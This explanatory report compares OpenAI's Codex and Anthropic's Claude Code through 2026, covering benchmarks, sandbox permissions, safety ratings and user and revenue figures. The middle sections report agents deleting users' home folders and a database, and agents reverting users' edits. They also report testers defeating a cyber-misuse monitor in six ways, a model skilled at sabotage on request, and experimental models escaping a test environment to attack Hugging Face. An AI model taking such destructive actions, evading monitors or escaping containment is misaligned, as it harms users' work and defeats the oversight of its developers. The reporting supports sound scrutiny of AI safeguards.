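In September, OpenAI was ahead at operating a computer and Anthropic at programming, the opposite of what the companies' own February scores had suggested. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of computer use, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, had the highest score yet on the Coding Agent Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from three programming benchmarks.

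In their review, *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, Every's staff praised GPT-6 Astra's writing, designs and use of other software, but Fable 5.1 did better on the complicated apps they tested.

That month Gradle, which makes a software build tool, ran a controlled comparison of a kind that was rare in February. It gave both agents the same one-line documentation bug, the same copy of the project and a limit of 50 turns. GPT-6 Astra worked in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. Both fixed the bug, but in quite different ways. The conditions were fair, but one small bug that both agents can fix is weak evidence of which is better.

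OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both from November. SemiAnalysis tested them on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance (Kan, Megalaa et al., *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second on its general intelligence index. A list published with Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2025) shows Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tied at 65.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, behind a system named Copilot Fusion at 71.2%.

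Anthropic's models seem to have a modest lead in programming at the end of 2026, but that does not make Claude Code the better choice for everyone. Artificial Analysis warns in *Coding Agent Benchmarks* that a high score on its index does not make an agent best for every kind of work, and that settings can change the results considerably.

Cost is also hard to compare from list prices alone. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Yet Kan and colleagues called Fable "smart but expensive". Both can be true if Fable uses more tokens per task.

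## Permissions, destructive commands and the dispute over safeguards

Developers using any agent had to decide how much it could do on their computers without asking. The Codex app had fairly strict defaults, and OpenAI trained its models not to destroy users' work. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk, and a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing the model without the safeguards it had promised. No ruling or penalty over the release appears to have become public by early December 2026.

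### What an agent could do without asking

The app used the same kind of sandbox as Codex CLI. On a Mac, it relied on Seatbelt, a macOS security feature, so the operating system blocked forbidden actions whatever command the model produced. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, the default sandbox turned off network access and prevented edits outside the current project.

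Suppose the owner of the online shop asks an agent to add printable receipts. The agent can edit files in the project's folder, or in its own worktree, without asking for permission. It can also search the web for instructions, but by default it gets cached copies of pages rather than live ones.

The agent then needs to download a package that creates PDF files. This requires network access, so the app asks the owner for permission and, if the owner agrees, runs the command with that access. A team that downloads packages every day can write a rule that lets this command run automatically, as OpenAI explained when it launched the app.

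The network restriction mainly protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. It also makes it harder for the agent to send private data elsewhere. Each rule that pre-approves a command saves an interruption but removes a chance to notice a mistake. If the agent picks the wrong package, for example, nobody sees the request before the download starts.

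Claude Code relied more on user approval. By default, it asked before editing files or running most commands that could change something, and users had to turn on its sandbox themselves. A Codex agent could therefore do more inside the project before stopping to ask, while the operating system limited what it could do outside the project.

Mowshowitz found it "weird" that OpenAI restricted Codex more than Anthropic restricted Claude Code, but he thought the decision was wise given the models' different abilities and risks. His comparison fits network access better than file edits, where Claude Code was stricter. When people used Codex locally, commands ran on their own computers rather than in the cloud sandbox he described, so a mistake could damage their files.

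Users of either tool could give up most of this protection to avoid interruptions. In July 2026, a later model, GPT-5.6, deleted files belonging to several Codex users who had done so. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects their reports. Matt Shumer, an early enthusiast for GPT-5.3-Codex, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a live database.

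Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said the deletions most commonly happened when users had enabled full access and turned off the sandbox and an automatic review feature (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to redefine the setting that stores the location of the user's home folder, to use it for temporary files, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Vaughan made the stronger claim that every reported deletion happened without the sandbox.

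### The destructive-action test

A sandbox cannot protect a project's files from the agent, because the agent has to be able to change them. Suppose the shop's owner corrects the wording of the receipts by hand while the agent is working in the same folder. The agent finds a change it did not make, treats it as an error and restores the last saved version of the file. This erases the owner's correction, and the sandbox does not block it because the agent is allowed to edit that file.

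OpenAI had noticed this problem in its own models, which were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits partway through a task. While training GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI had a second model play the user and make conflicting edits, and rewarded the agent for leaving those edits alone. It then built a test of whether agents preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. The first results appeared in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), and the last two scores below come from its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

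| Model | Score for avoiding destructive actions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 66% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 75% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% |

Mowshowitz summarised the progress as 66% to 76% to 88%, which leaves out the two GPT-5.1 models. More than half of that gain came with GPT-5.3-Codex, for unclear reasons. OpenAI had already used the simulated user to train GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored only one point more than the model before it. The only new measure OpenAI described for GPT-5.3-Codex was an added Codex CLI instruction to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI did not say whether the test included that instruction. If it did, part of the improvement came from the harness.

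Mowshowitz liked the effort but pointed out that the remaining 12% meant "you can't fully rest easy". OpenAI did not publish the test's tasks or say how many there were. The test presumably concentrates on situations where agents tend to go wrong, so the figure does not mean that users lost work in 12% of their sessions.

He also observed that a handful of commands cause most of the serious trouble. They delete a folder and its contents, remove files that Git is not tracking, discard uncommitted edits, or overwrite the history in a shared copy of the project. He proposed that before running one of these, the model should stop and consider whether the command is necessary and what it might damage. This would take a little time but would not interrupt the user to ask for permission. He acknowledged that a model might evade such a check, but thought training could probably solve that.

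The check would not catch every accident. In the July deletions, the model tried to delete a temporary folder but targeted the wrong one. Checking whether the deletion was necessary would not have helped unless the model also confirmed the folder's location.

OpenAI's later results make the 88% look less reassuring. In March it reported on a harder test, in which an agent had to undo its own changes after a long job while leaving a simulated user's work intact. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the best score on the original test, scored 8% on preserving the user's work, compared with 18% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 53% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had trained its agents for this kind of cleanup by the time it released GPT-5.4, which helps explain the newer model's lead. In February, users would have been wise to commit their own work before asking Codex to clean up after a long run.

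### Why OpenAI rated the model "High"

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of rules for managing severe risks from its models. A model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of important software flaws.

OpenAI used three tests:

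- **Capture the flag:** professional-level puzzles in which the model finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex.
- **CVE-Bench:** finding and exploiting known flaws in real web applications, as a measure of consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%.
- **Cyber Range:** attacks of many steps on a simulated company network. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. One success in 16 attempts was enough.

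GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a well-protected real one. The security company Irregular also tested the model on longer scenarios with more realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI still gave it a High rating as a precaution, because the company could not rule out that the model had these abilities. Mowshowitz praised that reasoning.

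The rating affected ordinary users too. Codex now monitored requests for signs of attacks and sent suspicious ones to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for Codex users. People doing legitimate security work could apply for trusted access. OpenAI expected the monitoring to affect very few requests, but it had accepted false alarms so that it would miss fewer attacks. On a set of difficult examples, only 37% of the user prompts and 24% of the model responses that the monitor flagged were flagged correctly. A developer repairing a login page might therefore have got the weaker model by mistake, although results on difficult examples don't show how often this happened in ordinary use.

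Hired testers also found six methods that defeated the monitor on all their test requests. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over this, since it had other protections and planned to fix the gaps. Mowshowitz replied that finding six methods implies that many more exist.

### The dispute over SB 53

These measures guard against people misusing the model. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, said OpenAI had neglected the risk of misalignment, in which the model acts against its developers' wishes. The Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex's High cybersecurity rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI had released the model without meeting it.

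Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, such a lapse would have been only a broken promise. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the law requires major AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, and bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because companies could write the plan themselves and change it when necessary.

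OpenAI had written in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, that internal experts agreed, and that the company was confident it complied with SB 53.

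OpenAI had monitored its employees' use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal risks. The dispute is mainly about whether the framework required more.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, looked into the matter and found the company's explanations unconvincing, according to Mowshowitz, who agreed with him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that both men thought the wording was unambiguous. Gallagher wrote it for the Midas Project, so this is the accuser's own account. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the text the same way. Gallagher noted that no independent body exists to settle such disagreements before a release.

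Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI should have put the safeguards in place even if it was right about the wording. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so it could not rule out that the model was capable of it. He argued that OpenAI should therefore have assumed the model was, following the reasoning it had just applied to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's substitutes for a proper test were weak. The one it named was Terminal-Bench, on which GPT-5.3-Codex had just set the record that OpenAI was advertising. Terminal-Bench tasks typically took the model only minutes, so the scores are weak evidence of how it handles work lasting days. Yet OpenAI's launch announcement promoted the model's ability to build complex games "over the course of days", and the system card reports that US government testers saw it make progress on difficult security tasks over tens of hours.

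OpenAI could reply that its game demonstrations relied on repeated prompts, and that it had seen no evidence of a tendency to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted covertly, though it was very good at sabotage when told to attempt it. This suggests that the model probably did not pose the danger the safeguards were meant to address. But Mowshowitz's second argument is still hard to answer, because SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework even when the risk of harm is low.

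Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI appeared to have violated SB 53 "in a meaningful way". But he was uneasy about the incentives, because the law would punish OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. He also doubted that fines would deter anyone. Gallagher put the maximum at $1 million per violation, and Mowshowitz wrote that in OpenAI's place he would not have delayed the release by even a day to avoid a few million dollars in fines.

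In February, California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether an investigation existed. In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which raised the question of the company's internal safeguards again. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. The attack does not show whether the February release was lawful, because the models involved were not GPT-5.3-Codex. But the disputed safeguards were supposed to reduce this kind of danger, in which a capable model acts on its own inside the company.

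In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state's attorney general sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centres on the Hugging Face attack and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and failing to follow its internal policies. The state sued under its public nuisance rules and its Unfair Competition Law, and is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of that law (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

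## User counts after February and measurements by outsiders

OpenAI reported about 1.6 million weekly Codex users in early March 2026 and more than 40 million in October, but since 9 July its totals have also included people who use ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks such as building spreadsheets and presentations. The last total that clearly covers Codex alone, from early June, is a little over 5 million. Most evidence from outside OpenAI puts Claude Code ahead among professional developers, though much of it misses the ways people use Codex.

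### OpenAI's counts from March to October

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | What the figure covered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | More than 1.6 million | Codex on all surfaces |
| About 10 March | 2 million | Codex on all surfaces |
| 8 April | 3 million | Codex on all surfaces |
| Mid- to late April | 4 million | Codex on all surfaces |
| 2 June | More than 5 million | Codex on all surfaces |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and, probably, ChatGPT Work |
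| 13 July | 7 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 14 July | 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 15 or 16 July | 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| About 21 August | 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 29 September | More than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| Mid-October | More than 40 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

All these totals come from OpenAI or its executives. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) noted that the July figure was an unaudited company estimate of weekly users, not paying customers.

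Codex's weekly users rose by about 9% a week between 4 March and 2 June, with the fastest growth in April. Altman announced 3 million on 8 April, and NeuronFeed's *OpenAI ships ChatGPT Images 2.0 and builds always-on agent platform* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, gave a total of 4 million two weeks later. Growth then slowed to roughly 3% a week by June, with the fifth million taking five or six weeks and the sixth about six. From 12 July, OpenAI announced another million almost every day.

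That acceleration began three days after OpenAI merged Codex into ChatGPT's desktop app, so the wider count may explain much of it. Reports differ on what the 6 million figure includes. 凤凰网 wrote that it covered both products, while The Next Web attributed it to Codex. The first reading is more likely, because OpenAI celebrated by resetting the limits for both.

In late September, OpenAI said that more than 35 million people a week used the two agents and more than 1.2 billion used ChatGPT, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). If the larger figure includes the smaller, about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users used either agent. Every's "How Codex Happened", as retold by 机器之心, gives the newest total, more than 40 million.

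### Windows, office workers and the July merger

The app's Windows version came out on 4 March. More than 500,000 developers had joined its waiting list, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex app lands on Windows after topping a million Mac downloads*. Codex gained roughly 400,000 weekly users over the next week or two, so the waiting list could account for the whole increase. However, some of those developers probably already used Codex in other ways, so they didn't add to the count.

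The mix of users began to change in spring. OpenAI said in June that knowledge workers, such as analysts and marketers, made up about 20% of Codex users, or about a million of the 5 million, and were growing more than three times as fast as developers. Most used Codex to produce reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. This was making comparisons with Claude Code less exact, since some of these people would have used Anthropic's Cowork rather than Claude Code.

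The larger change came on 9 July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, launched ChatGPT Work and folded the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app, as 董 reported. The Codex app, which had drawn a million downloads in February, had been a separate product for five months. On a Mac, the new ChatGPT app still identifies itself to the operating system as Codex, according to 机器之心.

Users of the merged app choose between Chat, Work and Codex. Work and Codex share one usage allowance, and both run on the Codex harness. Latent Space (2026) concluded that everyone who uses Work is now a user of the Codex harness, "even if they aren’t traditional engineers". That describes the software correctly, but it makes "Codex user" a very broad category. An accountant who asks Work to turn last month's sales into slides would count the same as a programmer who runs five agents all day.

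OpenAI did not publish separate totals for the two products. 凤凰网 noted that outsiders could not tell how many people in the July figures had moved from the old app and how many were ChatGPT users who had triggered the new features for the first time. OpenAI was also steering people into the new desktop app, so some of the growth may have come from people who had not decided to try Codex.

Reports soon began to omit ChatGPT Work when describing the user count. 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) opened by stating that Codex had 20 million active users, following a post by Thibault Sottiaux. It later quoted internal OpenAI data, obtained by CNBC, in which the 20 million was the combined count for the company's coding and work agents. A similar error occurred in February, when a count for all of Codex was reported as a count for the app.

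### Resetting limits at each milestone

When Codex reached 3 million weekly users, Altman reset everyone's usage limits and promised to do so again at every further million up to 10 million. A reset restores a subscriber's full allowance before the period ends, according to Business Today's *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users* (2026).

If the owner of the online shop uses up the week's allowance on Wednesday, they have to buy credits or wait, unless there is a reset. A reset on Thursday allows two more days of work. OpenAI then processes more tokens and has one more active user on each of those days, but its weekly user count stays the same because the owner had already used Codex on Monday.

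A reset can still raise the weekly count indirectly. Someone who gave up on Codex in May may come back to try a fresh allowance, and one visit is probably enough to be counted. Someone else may stay with Codex instead of moving to Claude Code when the allowance runs out. Each new user brings the next milestone and its reset closer.

According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reset usage limits at 6 million users in July and temporarily removed the five-hour limit from the Plus, Business and Pro plans. At 7 million it gave users a reset they could save for later, and it reset limits again at 8 and 9 million. These milestones came so quickly that a Plus subscriber could do several weeks' worth of work in a few days.

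The usage figures fit this. Altman said on 14 July that use of OpenAI's agents was about 2.5 times what it had been a week earlier. Weekly users had risen by no more than about 60% since early June, so the average user was using the agents at least 50% more. Either resets or a better model would produce that increase. Resets are a weaker explanation for the growth in users, because the number of users doubled in the month after it reached 10 million, the last milestone Altman's promise covered.

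On 15 July, OpenAI's Sottiaux also offered $100 in Codex credits to the first 10,000 people who told the company what they liked about GPT-5.6 Sol or why they had switched to it. Posts from that week about switching are therefore poor evidence. Anthropic similarly tried to keep its customers by resetting all Claude limits on the evening of the GPT-5.6 launch and twice extending access to its model Fable 5. These measures probably raised Claude Code's activity in July too.

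### OpenAI's study of its own users and employees

The most detailed account of who uses Codex is *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), by OpenAI's economists. It compares people on personal ChatGPT plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's employees. Software classified the messages so that the researchers did not have to read them. The figures below are from June.

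| Group | Used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of the text that Codex and ChatGPT produced | Never ran two agents at once in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal plans | Fewer than 1% | 16.5% | 63.9% |
| Business plans | 17.3% | 63.3% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI workers | Almost all | 99.8% | 10.7% |

The first two columns show how concentrated use was. On personal plans, fewer than 1% of users used Codex in a month, but they generated about a sixth of the output tokens.

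Until August 2025, the average OpenAI employee used Codex for less than 10% of their tokens, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). The average engineer passed 50% by December, and lawyers, finance staff and recruiters did so around April 2026. In some of these departments, Codex's share rose from about 20% to 75% within a month. By June, the median researcher was generating 56 times as much text with the two products as in November, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as much.

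Constantin (2026) objected in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every number came from the company that sells Codex. David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, who co-wrote the paper, work at universities, but OpenAI paid them as contractors for the study. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the analysis because it depends on private messages.

Even if the employee data are accurate, they are a poor guide to other workplaces, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's workers have no usage limits, know the models well and can ask colleagues for help, and the jump in spring coincided with a company campaign that included training sessions. A lawyer elsewhere has to ask the IT department for access first. The 13-fold figure also measures the amount of text rather than the amount of legal work.

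Constantin's objection is weaker for results that do not make OpenAI look good. A company trying to exaggerate Codex's reach would be unlikely to report that fewer than 1% of individual users had tried it in a month. It would also be unlikely to report that about two thirds of outside users never used parallel agents, the app's main selling point, during the week studied.

That last result is hard to reconcile with another OpenAI figure. Axios reported in June, from a different OpenAI document, that more than 60% of users ran several Codex tasks at once at some point during the day. Johnston and colleagues, whose figure is better documented, counted only agents in separate threads that worked at the same time for more than 30 seconds. This stricter definition may explain part of the gap, but the gap seems too large for it to be the full explanation.

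The growth figures don't quite agree either. The paper reports that weekly users grew "more than fivefold" between 1 January and 1 June. OpenAI claimed that month that they had grown more than sixfold since the app's launch on 2 February. Codex was already growing in January, so the longer period should show the larger increase. Fidji Simo's estimate for the start of the year implies at least sevenfold growth. Perhaps the researchers defined users differently or chose a cautious phrase.

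Since August 2025, the number of non-developers using Codex had grown 137-fold on personal plans and 189-fold on business plans. OpenAI did not give the starting numbers, which must have been tiny. The researchers classified people by what they mostly asked Codex to do, so a programmer who used it mainly for memos would count as a non-developer.

According to a note under the paper's growth chart, the labels were based on each person's requests in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. If the researchers applied that rule strictly, anyone who tried Codex in August 2025 and had given up by May would have no label and would be missing from the chart. That would make the early numbers too small and the growth too large.

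### Traces in public code

Outsiders cannot see Codex's user accounts, but they can look at code on GitHub. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis on 5 February, estimated that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits. It predicted that this share would exceed 20% of daily commits by the end of the year. Anthropic later quoted the 4% figure and added that the share had doubled in a month.

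This kind of measurement works because Claude Code normally marks its commits as its own. The method misses private projects, where companies keep most of their code, and developers who remove the mark. Its main limitation is that it cannot rank Claude Code against Codex, because work that Codex does on a developer's own computer, as in the desktop app, usually appears under the developer's name.

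By early November, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market*, an index of coding agents, had attributed 214.1 million public commits and pull requests to agents, 83% of them to Claude Code. In late August, Amplifying (2026) had put Claude Code at 77% of 136.1 million. Some of these estimates can move by 30% to 40% from one measurement to the next, so the rise in Claude Code's share may not be real.

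The index also counts different units for different tools. Suppose three developers each use an agent to add the same gift-wrapping option to an online shop. The first uses Claude Code and saves the work in five marked commits, which add five to the index. The second uses Codex in the cloud, which opens one pull request and adds one. The third uses the Codex app and commits the result under their own name, which adds nothing. Amplifying warns against treating its index as a like-for-like ranking.

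Amplifying also checks the share of recent public pull requests that show signs of any agent. The share was 21% in both August (of 600 pull requests) and November (of 1,805). These figures are not a test of the SemiAnalysis forecast, which covered only commits by Claude Code, but they show no sign of a surge in the autumn.

Amplifying can track only the pull requests that Codex's cloud service opens. The service opened about 172,000 in the week to 23 August, 9% fewer than the week before. In a recent sample, people averaged a little over two each. At that rate, about 76,000 people would account for the whole week's total, less than 2% of the number of users Codex had in June. A fall in these pull requests could simply mean that people were moving from the cloud service to the desktop app.

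Developers accepted 87.5% of Codex's public pull requests over eight weeks in the summer, or about 1.13 million out of 1.29 million. That sounds like a good mark for quality, but the other details make it less impressive:

- Half of the accepted changes in a sample of 120 went in within 20 minutes.
- Only 20% had a review by another person. In projects that belonged to companies or had at least 10 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, the figure was 32%.
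- About 62.5% touched a file of tests.

In many of these cases, people must have been accepting an agent's work on their own projects. Even the review figures are uncertain. In a broader count by Amplifying, only 2.9% of accepted changes had a review of any kind, including reviews by bots. The small sample's rate for human reviews alone is higher than that, so it probably contains too many carefully run projects.

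### Downloads and company spending

Developers can install the command-line versions of Codex and Claude Code through npm, a public library of software packages that reports download counts. Codex averaged 15.7 million npm downloads a week in August, according to Amplifying, which gives a figure of 22.6 million for Claude Code in a publication titled *Claude Code*.

Neither number is a count of people. Companies often test their software on temporary machines that install everything afresh, so one project can download Codex hundreds of times a day. In the week from 30 April to 6 May, downloads of Codex jumped from under a million a day to between 13 and 46 million, then quickly fell back. Amplifying attributed the jump to automated traffic. That week accounts for about 44% of all the npm downloads Codex had ever had.

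Download counts from npm also exclude the Codex desktop app, which people get elsewhere, and many Claude Code users, because Anthropic now recommends a different installer. Claude Code's lead on npm therefore probably understates its lead over the Codex command-line tool, and it doesn't measure use of the app.

Data from companies better show what professionals choose. In late July, The Information interviewed several businesses for *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*. Many engineers did not want to leave Claude Code even as it became more expensive, according to 虎嗅网. Among more than 200 companies that the firm Weave tracks, the cost per Claude Code user more than doubled in the first half of 2026, yet the number of active users tripled. At the software company Workato, Claude Code accounted for 80% of AI coding tool use and Codex for 20%.

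Workato is one company, and Weave's customers are businesses that pay to have their engineers' output measured. Neither set of figures includes students, hobbyists or people working alone, who are the most likely to use Codex through a ChatGPT plan they already have. Both also end before the August count of 20 million.

An earlier measure of spending gave a similar result. Ramp, which manages company expenses, found that Anthropic's share of business invoices for AI chatbots had passed 60% in February, up from just over 10% a year earlier, while OpenAI's had fallen from almost 90% to about 35%, Kahn reported. The invoices came only from Ramp's customers and covered AI subscriptions in general, so they don't show spending on coding separately. OpenAI named Ramp among the companies that had given Codex to all their developers.

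### Claude Code's users and revenue

Anthropic has never published a total for Claude Code's users. In mid-February it said only that weekly users had doubled since 1 January. Latent Space put the number at roughly 2 million that month and noted that Anthropic had given no update by July. 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) claimed that Codex had less than a quarter as many weekly users as Claude Code in the first quarter. Latent Space's estimate would mean that Codex had well over half as many by early March. Neither comparison has a firm basis without a figure from Anthropic.

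The growth rates are easier to compare. Doubling in six weeks is growth of about 12% a week. Codex's weekly users slightly more than tripled between the start of the year and 4 March, or about 13% a week. The two products therefore grew at nearly the same rate over the whole winter, although much of Codex's growth came in a single week.

On 9 February, Sherwood News' *OpenAI tells employees it is growing again* relayed a CNBC report that OpenAI employees were passing around a chart showing Codex taking market share from Claude Code. CNBC had seen a screenshot, but the report did not say whether "share" meant users, revenue or something else. OpenAI cannot directly see Claude Code's usage, so at least the Claude Code side of the chart must have been an estimate.

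Even so, the claim is plausible. Suppose Claude Code had 2 million weekly users when the Codex app came out and grew by 12% that week, while Codex grew from 0.83 million to 1.33 million. Codex's share of their combined users would have risen from 29% to 37%, even though Claude Code gained 240,000 users.

Claude Code's revenue run rate was about $2.5 billion in February. According to 虎嗅网, it passed $6 billion by the end of March, $10 billion by the end of April and $14 billion in June. It almost stopped growing in July. The data firm TickerTrends estimated it at $14.26 billion on 6 July and $14.35 billion three weeks later.

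| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of agents, August | 20 million, including ChatGPT Work | No total published |
| Estimated run rate of the coding agent, 10 August | $8.83 billion | $15.12 billion |
| Growth of that estimate over four weeks | 20.8% | 5.2% |
| Company run rate, end of July | More than $40 billion | About $65 billion |
| Company revenue, April to June | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |

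The estimate for Codex deserves little trust. OpenAI does not publish Codex's revenue, so TickerTrends estimated OpenAI's business revenue and assumed that 45% of it came from Codex. Because that percentage is fixed, the 20.8% is just the growth of OpenAI's estimated business revenue, and it would be the same whether Codex's true share were rising or falling. The estimate for Claude Code at least starts from a figure that Anthropic published, though that figure was six months old by August.

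The company-wide revenue totals are more reliable but cover much more than coding agents. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from selling its models to businesses and to other coding products, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Anthropic also records some sales through cloud companies differently than OpenAI would, which makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it would if both used the same rules.

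User counts and revenue therefore favoured different companies in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was announcing millions of new users a week, while Anthropic earned more, both in total and, as far as anyone can estimate, from its coding agent. A student on ChatGPT's free plan adds to OpenAI's user count but not to its revenue, whereas an engineer whose employer pays for heavy use of Claude Code might bring in hundreds of dollars a month. Businesses provide more than half of Claude Code's revenue, according to Amplifying.

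In August, OpenAI's new users appeared to be starting to bring in money. CNBC reported that the run rate of OpenAI's business sales had risen by about 50% since the start of the quarter, compared with 35% for the whole company. OpenAI's managers named Codex as one of the reasons but did not say how much it contributed.
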